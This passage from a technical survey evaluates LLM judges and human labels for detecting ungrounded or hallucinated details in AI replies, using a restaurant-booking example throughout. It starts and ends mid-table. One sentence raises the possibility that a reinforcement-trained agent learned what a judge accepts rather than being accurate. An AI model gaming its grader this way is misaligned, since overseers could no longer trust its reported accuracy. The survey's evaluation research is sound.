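| Quotation: the sentence repeats the source | 66.5% | the tool call and source text exist, and the names and numbers match | whether they have the same role |
| Compression: it shortens the source | 10.5% | the tool call and source text exist | whether the summary is faithful |
| Inference: it follows from the source | 22.9% | the tool call and source text exist | whether the conclusion follows |

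Yu and colleagues require the source text to be an exact copy of part of the tool's output. A program could verify this in every case, but they ask a judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, to check the tool call, the source text and the relation.

The published prompts show why a program would be better for the first of these. The record-generation prompt numbers all tool calls in a single sequence, so "GoogleSearch_3" means that the third call was a search. The judge's prompt numbers each tool's calls separately, so the same label would mean the third search. In one published example, the agent cites "GoogleSearch_3" after only one search. A judge that followed its instructions literally would reject this correct citation, whereas a program would have made the mismatch obvious in testing.

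Reinforcement learning raised the share of answers with fully valid sources from 77.5% to 93.6%, according to the judge. Yu and colleagues report no human check of these verdicts. They also rewarded the agent during training for passing the same kinds of checks, so the agent may partly have learned what a judge accepts.

A sentence can cite a real source and still include details that aren't in it. Suppose the assistant writes "Luigi's on King Street has a table at 7:30 pm" and cites the booking tool's "Luigi's, 2026-06-12T19:30". The tool call exists and the quoted text is exact, but the quote doesn't mention King Street. To catch this, a program or judge has to compare each name, time and place in the sentence with the cited text.

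### Citations checked in two stages

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, used a program for the easy cases and a judge for the rest. BibTeX is a reference format with separate fields for the title, author, year and so on. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, for the BibTeX entries of 931 papers, and compared each field with bibliographic databases. This measures factual correctness, because the models hadn't received the databases, but the same two stages could check values against a conversation and tool results.

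The program first normalised the values, for example by ignoring capitalisation in titles and removing web prefixes from DOIs, the permanent identifiers of papers. It then labelled each field correct, missing or not applicable, or left it for the judge. This settled 21,631 of the 23,103 applicable fields, or 93.6%. Rao and Callison-Burch also give a figure of 94.1%, which is consistent with also counting the fields that didn't apply as settled.

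Matching worked so well largely because each value was in a labelled field. The program compared a year only with the correct year, never with a page number that happened to be the same. A date in a chat reply has no such label, so a match there is weaker evidence.

A list of aliases also worked well because the possible names were known in advance. The program used 141 variants of the names of 40 journals and conferences. Only 99 of the 2,793 journal or conference values reached the judge, and 94 of those were wrong. A booking agent could have a similar list for airports or branches of a restaurant chain, but not for every name a user might mention.

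### The judge's errors on the remaining fields

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite judged the remaining 1,472 fields by answering two questions, which led to three labels:

- **P, partially correct:** the value overlaps meaningfully with a correct one, such as a shortened list of authors.
- **S, substituted:** there is no such overlap, and the value clearly comes from another paper.
- **F, fabricated:** neither applies, so the value appears to be invented.

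One person then labelled 521 fields by the same procedure, including some from two later experiments in which the models could use a reference database.

| | Human: F | Human: P | Human: S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: F | 98 | 44 | 16 | 158 |
| Judge: P | 1 | 252 | 12 | 265 |
| Judge: S | 13 | 16 | 69 | 98 |
| Total | 112 | 312 | 97 | 521 |

The judge and the human agreed on 419 fields (80.4%), with a kappa of 0.67. The judge was harsher than the human. If F and S count as flags and P as a pass, the judge flagged 60 of the 312 fields that the human passed (19%) and passed 13 of the 209 that the human flagged (6%).

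Much of the judge's harshness came from one field, the type of publication. The judge called "misc" fabricated when the correct type was "article", while the human considered it imprecise but partially correct. Such cases account for 37 of the 44 fields that the judge labelled F and the human labelled P. Without this field, kappa rises to 0.77. A short table of related types would have let the program settle these cases without a judge.

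The judge also had trouble with DOIs, agreeing with the human on only 47 of 76. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the 29 disagreements to papers with one DOI for the preprint and another for the published version. They say the judge labelled these S and the human labelled them P. But only 16 fields in the table have that combination, so at least 13 of the disagreements must have another cause.

In a few cases the judge was too lenient. It called two DOIs that began with the same publisher's code a partial match, although they belonged to different papers. This error is more serious for a provenance judge, since two booking references that differ by one character refer to different bookings. For identifiers, a failed match should be final once the program has removed differences in format.

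### What the second stage can't correct

The judge in the BibTeX study had no label for "correct". If the program failed to match a title because of a small formatting difference, the judge could at best call it partially correct. Replacing the judge's labels with the human's changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, but the human had the same three labels, so a large change was impossible. A provenance judge that reviews failed matches needs a "grounded" label, or it can't clear a time or name that the program wrongly flagged.

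Errors that the program passes are harder to correct, because they never reach the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch accepted an author list if the first author's surname was right, and 90.7% of lists passed. When they required all the surnames to match, only 79.6% did. The stricter rule rejected 310 more lists:

| Reason for the mismatch | Share of the 310 |
|---|---|
| some authors missing | 33% |
| same names written differently | 27% |
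| mostly different authors | 23% |
| extra authors | 17% |

The lenient rule had therefore passed more than 200 flawed lists, while the strict rule alone would have rejected about 80 good ones. The strict rule is the better choice when a judge is the second stage, because the judge can clear the good lists and still catch the flawed ones.

The human check of 521 fields would not have revealed this problem, because it covered only fields that the judge had labelled. *Beyond Scalars* (2026), which evaluated reasoning with a similar two-stage design, has the same gap. Its manual audit found over 95% agreement on 100 of the judge's verdicts but didn't cover the answers that the program had decided. A team that uses both stages should also have people check a sample of the values that the program passed.

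## Whether the judge is asked for what is absent or what is false

When exact matching can't settle whether a detail has a source, a judge is needed. How it labels a detail such as King Street depends on whether it is prompted to flag details that are absent from the conversation and tool results or details that are false. Both kinds of prompt often use the word "hallucination" and produce yes-or-no labels, so a developer can easily choose the wrong one.

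In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues gave seven judges the same 900 answers under both kinds of prompt and compared the verdicts with human labels. The labels record factual correctness, so the published error counts need some reworking before they can be used to evaluate provenance checks.

### Two definitions of an error

Valjakka and colleagues compare an answer *a* with a reference *R*, the short correct answer that comes with each question in a dataset. They treat the answer as a set of claims *c* and define two labels, each of which is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise:

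- Faithfulness: y_faith(a, R) = 1[∃ c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊭ c]
- Factual correctness: y_fact(a, R) = 1[∃ c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊨ ¬c ∨ (verifiable(c) ∧ ¬true(c))]

Here R ⊭ c means the reference doesn't give enough evidence for the claim, and R ⊨ ¬c means it contradicts the claim. A verifiable claim is a specific one, such as a date, name or number. An answer therefore fails on faithfulness if it makes any claim the reference doesn't support, but it fails on correctness only if a claim contradicts the reference or gets a specific fact wrong.

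One question in the study asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference is "Melbourne". A model answered "Melbourne" and added that it is the capital of the state of Victoria. The table compares that answer with three invented variations:

| Answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | pass | pass |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | fail | pass |
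| Melbourne, the capital of Tasmania | fail | fail |
| Sydney | fail | fail |

The definitions disagree only about Victoria, which is true but missing from the reference. King Street is the same kind of detail.

An answer can be correct without being faithful to the reference, but a false answer is always unfaithful, because a true reference can't support a false claim. So a judge that passes an answer people found to be false is wrong under both definitions. A judge that flags an answer people found to be true may be wrong about correctness but right about faithfulness.

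The reference differs from a record in two ways. The models that wrote the answers never received it and answered from memory, so strictly speaking even "Melbourne" has no source in their conversation. The reference also leaves out the user's question. Valjakka and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and replies "Paris, the capital of France". They treat the added phrase as absent from the reference, but a provenance judge should count it as grounded because the user supplied it. The study is still useful because its judges also compare a response with a text and decide what to do about details that the text lacks.

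### Seven judges under both prompts

Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered the same 300 questions. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, looking facts up where the reference wasn't enough, and found errors in 401. A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers independently, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.81.

The first prompt, called the absence prompt here, defines a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and forbids outside knowledge. The falsehood prompt counts only contradictions and specific false details as hallucinations. It includes a warning that "absent" doesn't mean "contradicted" and a series of yes-or-no questions for the judge to work through. The judges had no search tool, so under the falsehood prompt they had to rely on their own knowledge for anything the reference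 didn't cover.

Adding up the published counts for the three models' answers gives these error rates against the human labels:

| Judge | Absence prompt: correct answers flagged | Absence prompt: incorrect answers missed | Falsehood prompt: correct answers flagged | Falsehood prompt: incorrect answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 1% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 4% | 12% | 16% |
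| GPT-5-nano | 34% | 12% | 13% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% | 11% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 12% | 19% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36% | 15% | 10% | 34% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43% | 27% | 5% | 65% |

The change was greatest for GPT-5.4 on the answers from Mistral-7B. Under the absence prompt, it caught all 153 incorrect answers but also flagged 144 of the 147 correct ones, for a kappa of 0.02. Its kappa rose to 0.62 under the falsehood prompt. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa on the same answers rose only from 0.69 to 0.71.

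The falsehood prompt is therefore the better choice with most judges for a benchmark of factual correctness. The exception is Llama-3-8B, which flagged so little under this prompt that it missed about two thirds of the incorrect answers. Valjakka and colleagues also tried a longer falsehood prompt with extra rules for special cases, but it did not consistently improve results.

Longer answers were harder to judge. Under the falsehood prompt, the three judges that agreed most often with the annotator differed from it on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or parts of words), and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A long answer has more details to check, and one mistake is enough to change the verdict on the whole answer. Judging each entity separately would limit the effect of each mistake.

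### What the flags mean for provenance

A provenance check should flag details that are absent from the conversation or tool results, even if they are true, so many of GPT-5.4's 144 "false positives" may be correct. Valjakka and colleagues likewise describe these flags as errors only with respect to factual correctness, and leave human labels for faithfulness to future work. Without those labels, nobody can say how many of the 144 answers contained something that the reference didn't support.

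Most of the correct answers probably contained something that was not in the reference. The references are usually a few words long, while the answers often run to several sentences. An entailment classifier, which tests only whether the reference supports the answer, flagged 94% of the correct answers across all three models as unsupported. That figure is probably too high, because the classifier may also reject good paraphrases, but it suggests that answers with nothing extra were rare.

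The set has too few answers in which every detail has a source to establish that a judge is good at checking provenance. GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 Mistral-7B answers, and a judge that flagged everything would have done almost the same. A proper test needs many fully sourced answers to show whether the judge flags too much.

The misses are more informative because every incorrect answer is also unfaithful, so a judge that passes one has made a provenance error too, unless the human label is wrong. Under the absence prompt, GPT-5.4 missed 4 of the 401 incorrect answers and Claude Opus 4.7 missed 43. These figures cover only the easier part of the task, since the judge may flag a false detail because it is false, even without noticing that it is absent from the source. The miss rate on true but absent details like King Street could be much higher.

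The falsehood prompt also made every judge miss more of the incorrect answers. GPT-5.4's misses rose from 1% to 12%, and Gemma-2-9B's from 15% to 34%. A provenance judge with this prompt would, by design, pass details that are true but unsourced. It would also pass more of the false ones, probably because it has to recognise that a detail is false instead of only noticing that it is missing from the conversation and tool results.

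### The question matters more than the length of the prompt

The falsehood prompt is much longer than the absence prompt, so the extra structure could have caused the improvement. Valjakka and colleagues tested this by writing two more prompts, a structured version of the absence prompt and a short version of the falsehood prompt. GPT-5-mini then judged all 900 answers with all four:

| Prompt | Kappa with human labels of correctness | Correct answers flagged (of 499) | Incorrect answers missed (of 401) |
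|---|---|---|---|
| Absence, short | 0.409 | 266 | 13 |
| Absence, structured | 0.305 | 317 | 15 |
| Falsehood, short | 0.714 | 60 | 67 |
| Falsehood, structured | 0.739 | 56 | 60 |

Changing the definition raised kappa by 0.31 with the short prompts and by 0.43 with the structured ones. Adding structure to the falsehood prompt raised it by 0.03, and the 95% interval reaches down to zero. Two sentences in the short falsehood prompt produced nearly the whole effect. One gave the definition, and the other noted that true information missing from the reference is not a hallucination.

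A provenance prompt can include the opposite note, that a detail the record neither contains nor implies is ungrounded even if it is true. One such sentence probably helps more than a long list of steps.

Structure did change the results for the absence prompt. With the structured version, the judge flagged 51 more correct answers, even though the prompt allowed clear paraphrases and anything that follows from the reference. The list of questions may have made the judge more thorough, if those answers contained unsupported details, or too strict, if they didn't. The human labels don't show which happened, because they don't record which details were absent.

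### Removing the extra details

A further experiment tested whether extra details caused the flags. Valjakka and colleagues took the 140 answers that both annotators had called correct and had GPT-5.6 Sol shorten each one to its main point. The model could only delete words, so it couldn't introduce new errors. People then compared each shortened answer with the original and rejected two that had lost the main point. The remaining 138 averaged 16 words, down from 48.

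GPT-5-mini judged both versions with the absence prompt. It flagged 73 of the original answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Deleting the extra text removed the flags from 45 answers and caused only 4 new flags.

This is a good sign for a provenance judge, because the absence prompt is meant to make the judge flag unsupported text, and more than half of the flagged answers passed once the extra text was removed. One of the answers that then passed had named Jimmy Carter, which was the entire reference, and added that he was the 39th president and had been involved with a housing charity since 1984. Neither number is in the reference, so a judge that treated the reference as the record should have flagged both.

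The 32 shortened answers that GPT-5-mini still flagged could be false positives, or they could still contain unsupported text, since the people who checked the cuts did not look for any that remained. GPT-5-mini also passed 65 of the original answers. Because the answers were so long and the references so short, many of these 65 probably contained unsupported details that it overlooked or accepted.

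The deleted text included advice as well as names and dates. For example, an answer about whether old dogs can learn tricks lost its advice to keep training sessions short and use treats. A judge that checks only entities would have nothing to flag there, so it would flag fewer of the same answers.

### Different judges, same wording

The two most capable judges in the study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, applied the absence prompt very differently. GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 correct answers, while Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 84. Claude's verdicts under this prompt agreed strongly with other judges' verdicts under the falsehood prompt, as if it were checking for false details rather than absent ones. Valjakka and colleagues did not identify the cause.

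Claude may have used its own knowledge despite the instruction not to, passing additions that it recognised as true. Or it may have checked little beyond whether the main answer matched the reference. It caught 89% of the incorrect answers, which fits both explanations, because many of those had the main answer wrong and either approach would detect that. A test with correct main answers and a mixture of true and false additions would distinguish the two explanations. If Claude flagged only the false additions, it would be relying on its own knowledge.

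Other experiments confirm that judges sometimes rely on their own knowledge instead of the text they should be checking against. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones of the same type, such as one person's name with another's. They then asked 13 judges whether an answer matched the reference. An answer that repeated the wrong name counted as correct, because the verdict depended only on the reference.

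In the published results, one of GPT-4o's largest drops was on science questions, where its accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with randomly chosen replacements. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points in any of the eight tests. Larger models were not reliably better, but a version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason before answering lost at most 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the standard version.

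The judges did worst on answers that matched the replaced reference, often rejecting them even though they had been given the matching text. Suppose the booking tool returned "Luigi's, Queen Street" and the assistant repeated it. A judge whose training data put Luigi's on King Street might flag the address, which would be a false positive for provenance even if the tool's data were wrong.

Lee and colleagues also found that the conflict mattered most where the judge had strong prior beliefs. When they chose a replacement that matched the judge's own answer, the drop nearly disappeared. The drop was larger for famous people used as replacements than for obscure ones, and for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. Most details in a booking are obscure and recent. A judge has no prior belief about a confirmation code or the time of a table on 12 June, so it should be less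 likely to overrule the tool result. The risk is greater for well-known places, companies and people.

A more direct prompt reduced GPT-4o's drop on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points, but reduced the drop when the replacements were plausible. GPT-4o is an old model, and GPT-5's results suggest that choosing a better judge can help more than rewording the prompt.

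These experiments used artificially altered references and short questions, and none tested a true detail that was missing from the reference. A judge could follow a reference that contradicts its prior knowledge and still accept a detail that is missing from the reference but matches that knowledge. Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour under the absence prompt is a reason to test this separately.

A few easy examples are not enough for such a test. All seven judges in Valjakka and colleagues' study passed a check of the falsehood prompt on six simple cases, including one with a true detail missing from the reference, but one of them, Llama-3-8B, then missed 65% of the incorrect answers in the main experiment. A team checking provenance should draw its test cases from real replies and include both true details with no source and sourced details that contradict common knowledge, because a judge that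 checks truth instead of provenance will get both kinds wrong.

### A judge that searches the web

Some judges are meant to check truth, and they can check single entities. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used one to produce training data in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They wanted to train a small classifier that uses a model's internal signals to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them, so they needed long answers with every entity already labeled.

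They gave the labelling to Claude Sonnet 4 with web search. For each answer, the judge works in three steps:

1. It picks out people, organisations, locations, dates, quantities and citations, copying the shortest possible span for each.
2. It searches the web for evidence.
3. It labels the entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information".

An entity has to be both real and correct in its sentence, so a real date attached to the wrong event should fail. Obeso and colleagues count both "Not Supported" and "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated. The judge occasionally returned an entity that wasn't in the answer, so a program discarded any span it couldn't find there word for word. A provenance judge that lists entities needs the same check.

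The output format suits provenance checks better than most of those in earlier sections because each entity gets its own verdict and a short explanation. But some spans are longer than a single entity. In one published example, "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the academy and the year could both be real and the connection between them false. Keeping the whole phrase lets the judge mark a wrong connection, but it locates the error less precisely.

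### How accurate the labels were

People checked a random sample of 50 spans by searching for evidence themselves, without seeing the judge's labels, and agreed with the judge on 84% of them. With so few spans, the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 92%. Obeso and colleagues don't give a kappa or report which way the disagreements went. The check covers only spans the judge had picked out, so it can't reveal entities the judge skipped.

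A language model rewrote 100 Wikipedia passages as dialogue, and a model then inserted 904 small factual errors, such as wrong dates and numbers. The judge found 729 of them (80.6%).

Whenever the judge picked out a span with a planted error, it labeled that span correctly. The 175 misses were therefore errors it never listed, apart from any that the program discarded because the wording didn't match. The judge was instructed to look for clear fabrications and not for small technical errors, which may explain some of the misses, since the planted errors were deliberately subtle.

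A provenance judge could fail in the same way if it correctly checks the details it lists but leaves others out. If the reply is "Luigi's on King Street, 7:30 pm, Friday 12 June" and the judge lists only the restaurant, time and date, it never checks King Street. A separate program could first extract names, dates and numbers from the reply, then require the judge to give a verdict on each. The team should also have people count the entities in a sample of replies.

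The judge failed to label 15.8% of the spans in the unaltered parts of the passages as supported. Obeso and colleagues treat this as a false-positive rate. It includes both spans that the judge called wrong and spans for which it found too little evidence, and the paper doesn't report them separately. They also note that material from Wikipedia is probably easier to verify than a model's natural errors, so the results on real answers could be worse.

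They also compared Claude Sonnet 4 with the more capable Claude Opus 4 as the judge, on 224 answers. Their classifiers scored about 0.01 higher against the labels from Opus 4, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This suggests that the choice of judge made little difference to the classifiers' scores. The comparison doesn't measure how often the two judges gave an entity the same label.

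### When a search confirms what the record lacks

A web search can confirm an entity that the conversation never contained, such as King Street, because the web and the conversation are different sources. The opposite error is just as likely, since much of what a tool returns is private:

| Detail in the reply | In the record? | What a search finds | Likely label from a web-search judge | Correct provenance label |
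|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luigi's | yes | the restaurant's website | supported | grounded |
| King Street, the real address | no | the same address | supported | ungrounded |
| Mill Road, an invented address | no | a different address | not supported | ungrounded |
| 7:30 pm, the time of the booking | yes | nothing | insufficient information | grounded |

Under Obeso and colleagues' rule, the booking time would count as hallucinated even though the tool returned it. Their judge receives the instruction the model was answering, so it could accept a name the user supplied. But the prompt has no place for tool results, and they say their method doesn't explicitly target text that contradicts a source the model received. Their labels suit their task, in which models answered general questions from memory. A classifier trained on those labels would also learn to separate true entities from false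 ones, and might accept King Street for the same reason as the judge.

When a judge is asked for what is false, the number of true but unsourced details it passes depends on the responding model. In the news summaries that Cao and colleagues labelled, even a perfect fact-checker would have caught fewer than half of the entities absent from the article. Better models tend to know more, so a larger share of what they add from memory may be true, and a fact-checker would then catch a smaller share.

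If an address has no source, search can still help a team decide how urgently to fix the problem by showing whether the address is also wrong. The judge prompt in *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process audio, makes a similar distinction. The judge can use search results, and a confirmed claim normally counts as grounded, but one rule is that "No evidence rescues invented provenance". A provenance judge could return two fields for each entity, one for its source in the record and one for the search result. King Street would then get "no source" in the first and "confirmed" in the second, and only the source field would determine whether it is flagged.

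## Human labels as examples for the judge and as its yardstick

Developers can describe in the judge's prompt what counts as ungrounded, and they can also include example responses in which people have marked the errors. They also use human labels to measure the judge's accuracy, so mistakes in the labels can both cause the judge to make errors and distort its accuracy score.

### Nine marked summaries of the same article

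FaithJudge is a method of this kind from the AI company Vectara and researchers at three universities. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, describe three steps:

1. Several language models summarise the same article.
2. People mark the unsupported spans in each summary, label how serious they are and point to the relevant part of the article.
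3. The judge reads these marked summaries, then decides whether a new summary of the same article contains a hallucination.

They tested the method on FaithBench, which has 75 articles with ten summaries each, all by different models. The judge received nine marked summaries and rated the tenth. The table compares its balanced accuracy with the best result the same model achieved on any of three zero-shot prompts:

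| Judge | Best zero-shot prompt | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

The best of the trained detectors, Vectara's own HHEM-2.1-Open, reached 66.7%. Every judge except the small Llama model gained 8.9 to 15.2 points from the examples. The gain came mostly from recall. With more examples, the judge found more of the errors and wrongly flagged only slightly more clean summaries.

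FaithBench exaggerates the gain somewhat because its creators chose articles on which earlier detectors had often disagreed. These detectors included HHEM-2.1-Open and a GPT-4o judge, so both probably scored lower than they would on ordinary articles. On summaries from another dataset, RAGTruth, the examples raised o3-mini-high's balanced accuracy from 80.3% to 84.9%. They helped more when the responses described a business from a structured data record, raising balanced accuracy from 75.1% to 85.1%. Of these tasks, describing a business from a record is the most similar to checking a reply against a tool result.

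### True details that the article lacks

FaithBench's annotators used the label "Benign" for information that is absent from the article but supported by general knowledge. King Street would be Benign if Luigi's really is there. The 84.0% for o3-mini-high leaves out Benign summaries and "Questionable" ones, where the annotators found the right label unclear. The published counts show how the judge handled all 750:

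| Human label | Summaries | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted (contradictory or unsupported) | 396 | 322 (81%) |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 (57%) |
| Benign | 84 | 34 (40%) |
| Consistent | 203 | 27 (13%) |

The judge therefore passed 60% of the summaries whose worst fault was a true but unsourced detail. The examples may have encouraged this, since the word "Benign" suggests such additions are acceptable. When the prompt offered Benign as a third answer, the judge chose it for only 10 of these 84 summaries and labeled 51 consistent.

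In a separate comparison, Tamber and colleagues counted Benign and Questionable summaries as errors, and the examples still raised balanced accuracy from 65.2% to 77.6%. A developer building a provenance judge should replace "Benign" in the examples with a neutral label such as "no source in the record".

### Why the source of the examples may matter

Examples from unrelated sources have helped much less. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 three randomly chosen examples that it had previously misjudged. Its F1 changed by between −0.005 and +0.011 across four datasets. General examples also gave mixed results on ToolHACE's tool responses.

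Models that work from the same article may make mistakes about the same sentence, so a marked error can point the judge to a passage to check. In the restaurant case, if people had marked King Street as ungrounded in several earlier replies to the same conversation, the judge would only have to recognise the street in the next reply. Examples from other conversations could teach it the general rule, but it would still have to search the record.

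If this explanation is right, part of FaithJudge's advantage comes from matching known errors. The judge may also reproduce the annotators' habits, because they labelled both the examples and the summary it is rating. Tamber and colleagues found some wrong annotations in FaithBench, and a judge that repeated such a mistake could be scored as correct.

No study has isolated the effect of giving the judge examples based on the same source text as the response it is checking. Tamber and colleagues used nine examples and Chen and colleagues used three, with different judges and data. A fairer comparison would be to give the FaithJudge model nine human-labelled summaries of other articles.

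The method takes a lot of human work because people must mark several responses to every source before the judge can use them. FaithBench needed 750 marked summaries for its 75 articles. Each live conversation with a booking assistant has a new record, so no marked replies exist for it. The method suits a fixed set of test conversations that a developer replays with every new model, because the same marked replies can be reused each time.

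Tamber and colleagues use it in a similar way, to rank models. Their ranking of the ten models in FaithBench differed from the human ranking in the order of 6 of the 45 pairs. Vectara's older ranking, based on HHEM, differed in 16. But a future model may make new kinds of mistakes, and the old examples would then help less.

### How often annotators are wrong

Chen and colleagues had people label 3,224 answers for a dataset called TRIVIA+. Three models had written the answers to questions using reference texts of up to about 94,000 characters. The annotators labelled each sentence, and one unsupported or contradicted sentence failed the whole answer.

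The annotators followed rules close to those for provenance. In one example, an answer correctly calls Pete Docter the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar, but the article gives only his surname and no job title, so the annotators had to label that sentence "Not Mentioned". They could use an article's timestamp to work out what "today" meant, and they had to accept even a clearly wrong statement if the article supported it.

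People still found the work difficult. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.46. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six votes on a sentence and removed the least accurate annotators partway through.

Annotators seem especially likely to overlook small errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth's original labels with a refined set and finds 1,546 cases where they differ. In 676 of these, the original annotators had marked nothing. A quarter of the 3,540 added spans were numerical or logical inconsistencies. The refined labels may contain mistakes too, but the comparison suggests that a judge can be scored as wrong for flagging an incorrect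 number that annotators missed.

### Reopening the labels of two older datasets

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C (235 summaries) and SummEval (1,600). Three experts had originally assessed each summary. Atasoy and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check the summaries again. Each model had to give a reason and copy the first unsupported span it found, kept as short as possible, or write "none".

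The two models and the original label did not all agree on 41 summaries in QAGS-C and 242 in SummEval. Two of the researchers independently reviewed all 41 and the first 100 of the 242. They agreed on 87.8% of the QAGS-C summaries and 83% of the SummEval ones, then discussed the ones they disagreed on.

The reviewers chose "hallucination" in 82.9% of the QAGS-C conflicts and 73.0% of those from SummEval. Many of the original labels were already "hallucination", so these figures don't show how often the models were right. The reviewers changed 22 of the 41 labels in QAGS-C and 78 of the 100 in SummEval. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 86.0% to 90.2% when measured against the new labels, and Gemini's rose from 87.7% to 96.2%.

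The published gains for SummEval are smaller, but they don't fit the other results. Atasoy and colleagues assume that the 142 unreviewed conflicts would have come out like the first 100. If so, the published counts imply an accuracy of about 95% for GPT-5 Mini and about 97% for Gemini, but the paper reports 91.0% and 90.7%.

### What the reviewers saw

Atasoy and colleagues conclude that fixed labels can understate how well models detect hallucinations. Their reviewers, however, saw both models' reasons and spans before deciding. The published counts show how closely the decisions followed those spans:

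| Models' output | QAGS-C: reviewers chose "hallucination" | SummEval: reviewers chose "hallucination" |
|---|---|---|
| at least one model marked a span | 29 of 30 | 65 of 71 |
| neither model marked a span | 5 of 11 | 8 of 29 |

The marked spans may have been real errors. But a specific claim of error with a reason is also more persuasive than a bare label, and this design can't separate the two effects. The reviewers had no written guidelines and used their own definitions of hallucination, so some changes may reflect a stricter definition, especially where a summary added something true.

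The models could also influence the final label directly. If the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, Atasoy and colleagues took a majority vote among the original label, the two models and the two reviewers. The reviewers' votes cancelled each other out, so if the two models agreed, their label became the final one. This could have decided at most 5 cases in QAGS-C and 17 in SummEval, because the reviewers had initially disagreed on only that many.

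People often adopt a model's suggestions even when they are free to reject them. In the labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, all five annotators chose 8% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested when they worked independently, and 38% when the software highlighted those labels in advance. Agreement between reviewers who have seen the same suggestions is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked without them. The same caution applies to the 87.8% and 83%, although choosing themes for a conversation is more subjective than checking a summary.

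Explanations can also help people notice a model's mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from a model. When they saw only its answer, they corrected 27.5% of its errors. When they also saw an explanation written by a language model, they corrected 47.5%, still less than half, and their agreement with correct answers rose from 62.5% to 89.2%.

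A blind review gives better evidence that old labels contain errors. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had four language models relabel 640 items from four other datasets. Two experts then checked the disputed items without seeing the original labels or the models' verdicts. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the original labels, depending on the dataset.

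Going by the published rates, these experts overturned about 46% of the disputed labels, compared with 54% and 78% in the review by Atasoy and colleagues. The models were older and the datasets different, so the visible reasons may not explain the gap. Nahum and colleagues also found that people miss errors without a model's influence. When their experts discussed disagreements, 69.3% of the changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", where one expert had noticed something the other had overlooked.

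Reviewers can use a model's reasons and still judge independently if they record their own decisions before seeing them. Annotators did this in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual study of labelling speakers' attributes, where the researchers revealed the model's output only afterwards. To check provenance, a reviewer could first mark the ungrounded entities in a reply, then look at the judge's list and record any changes separately. The first labels would be used to measure agreement, and the changes would show what the judge had helped the reviewer find.

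### Errors that people and models share

Reviewing only disagreements has another problem, which hiding the models' reasons would not solve. Changing an original label can only raise the models' scores if both reject it, and can only lower them if both accept it. Atasoy and colleagues reviewed labels that both models rejected but not those that both accepted. Nahum and colleagues also kept the original label wherever their combined models agreed with it.

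A few wrong labels in the closed cases, where the verdicts were unanimous, could cancel the reported gains. QAGS-C had 194 such summaries. If 10 of their labels were wrong, GPT-5 Mini's true accuracy would be no higher than its original score. For Gemini, 20 would have to be wrong.

Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that people and models make some of the same mistakes. The researchers deliberately replaced about 15% of the TRIVIA+ labels with wrong ones. In one version, they used labels from annotators who had disagreed with the final decision. In another, they flipped labels at random. The plain judge's published accuracies imply that it agreed with about 42% of the dissenting annotators' wrong labels but only 22% of the random ones. People and judges probably struggle with the same difficult answers.

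OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a check with the same gap. A grading model with web access looked for factual errors in ChatGPT's answers, and people who independently assessed the claims it had extracted agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people did. The system card doesn't mention inspecting the agreements. The check also measured whether claims were factually correct, not where they came from.

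A better review would include a random sample of the cases where everyone agreed, which would also make a later statistical correction of the judge's results more reliable.

### Wrong labels as a yardstick

Chen and colleagues' experiments also show how different mistakes in the labels change a judge's apparent accuracy. They scored the same verdicts by Claude Sonnet 3.5 against clean labels and several flawed sets:

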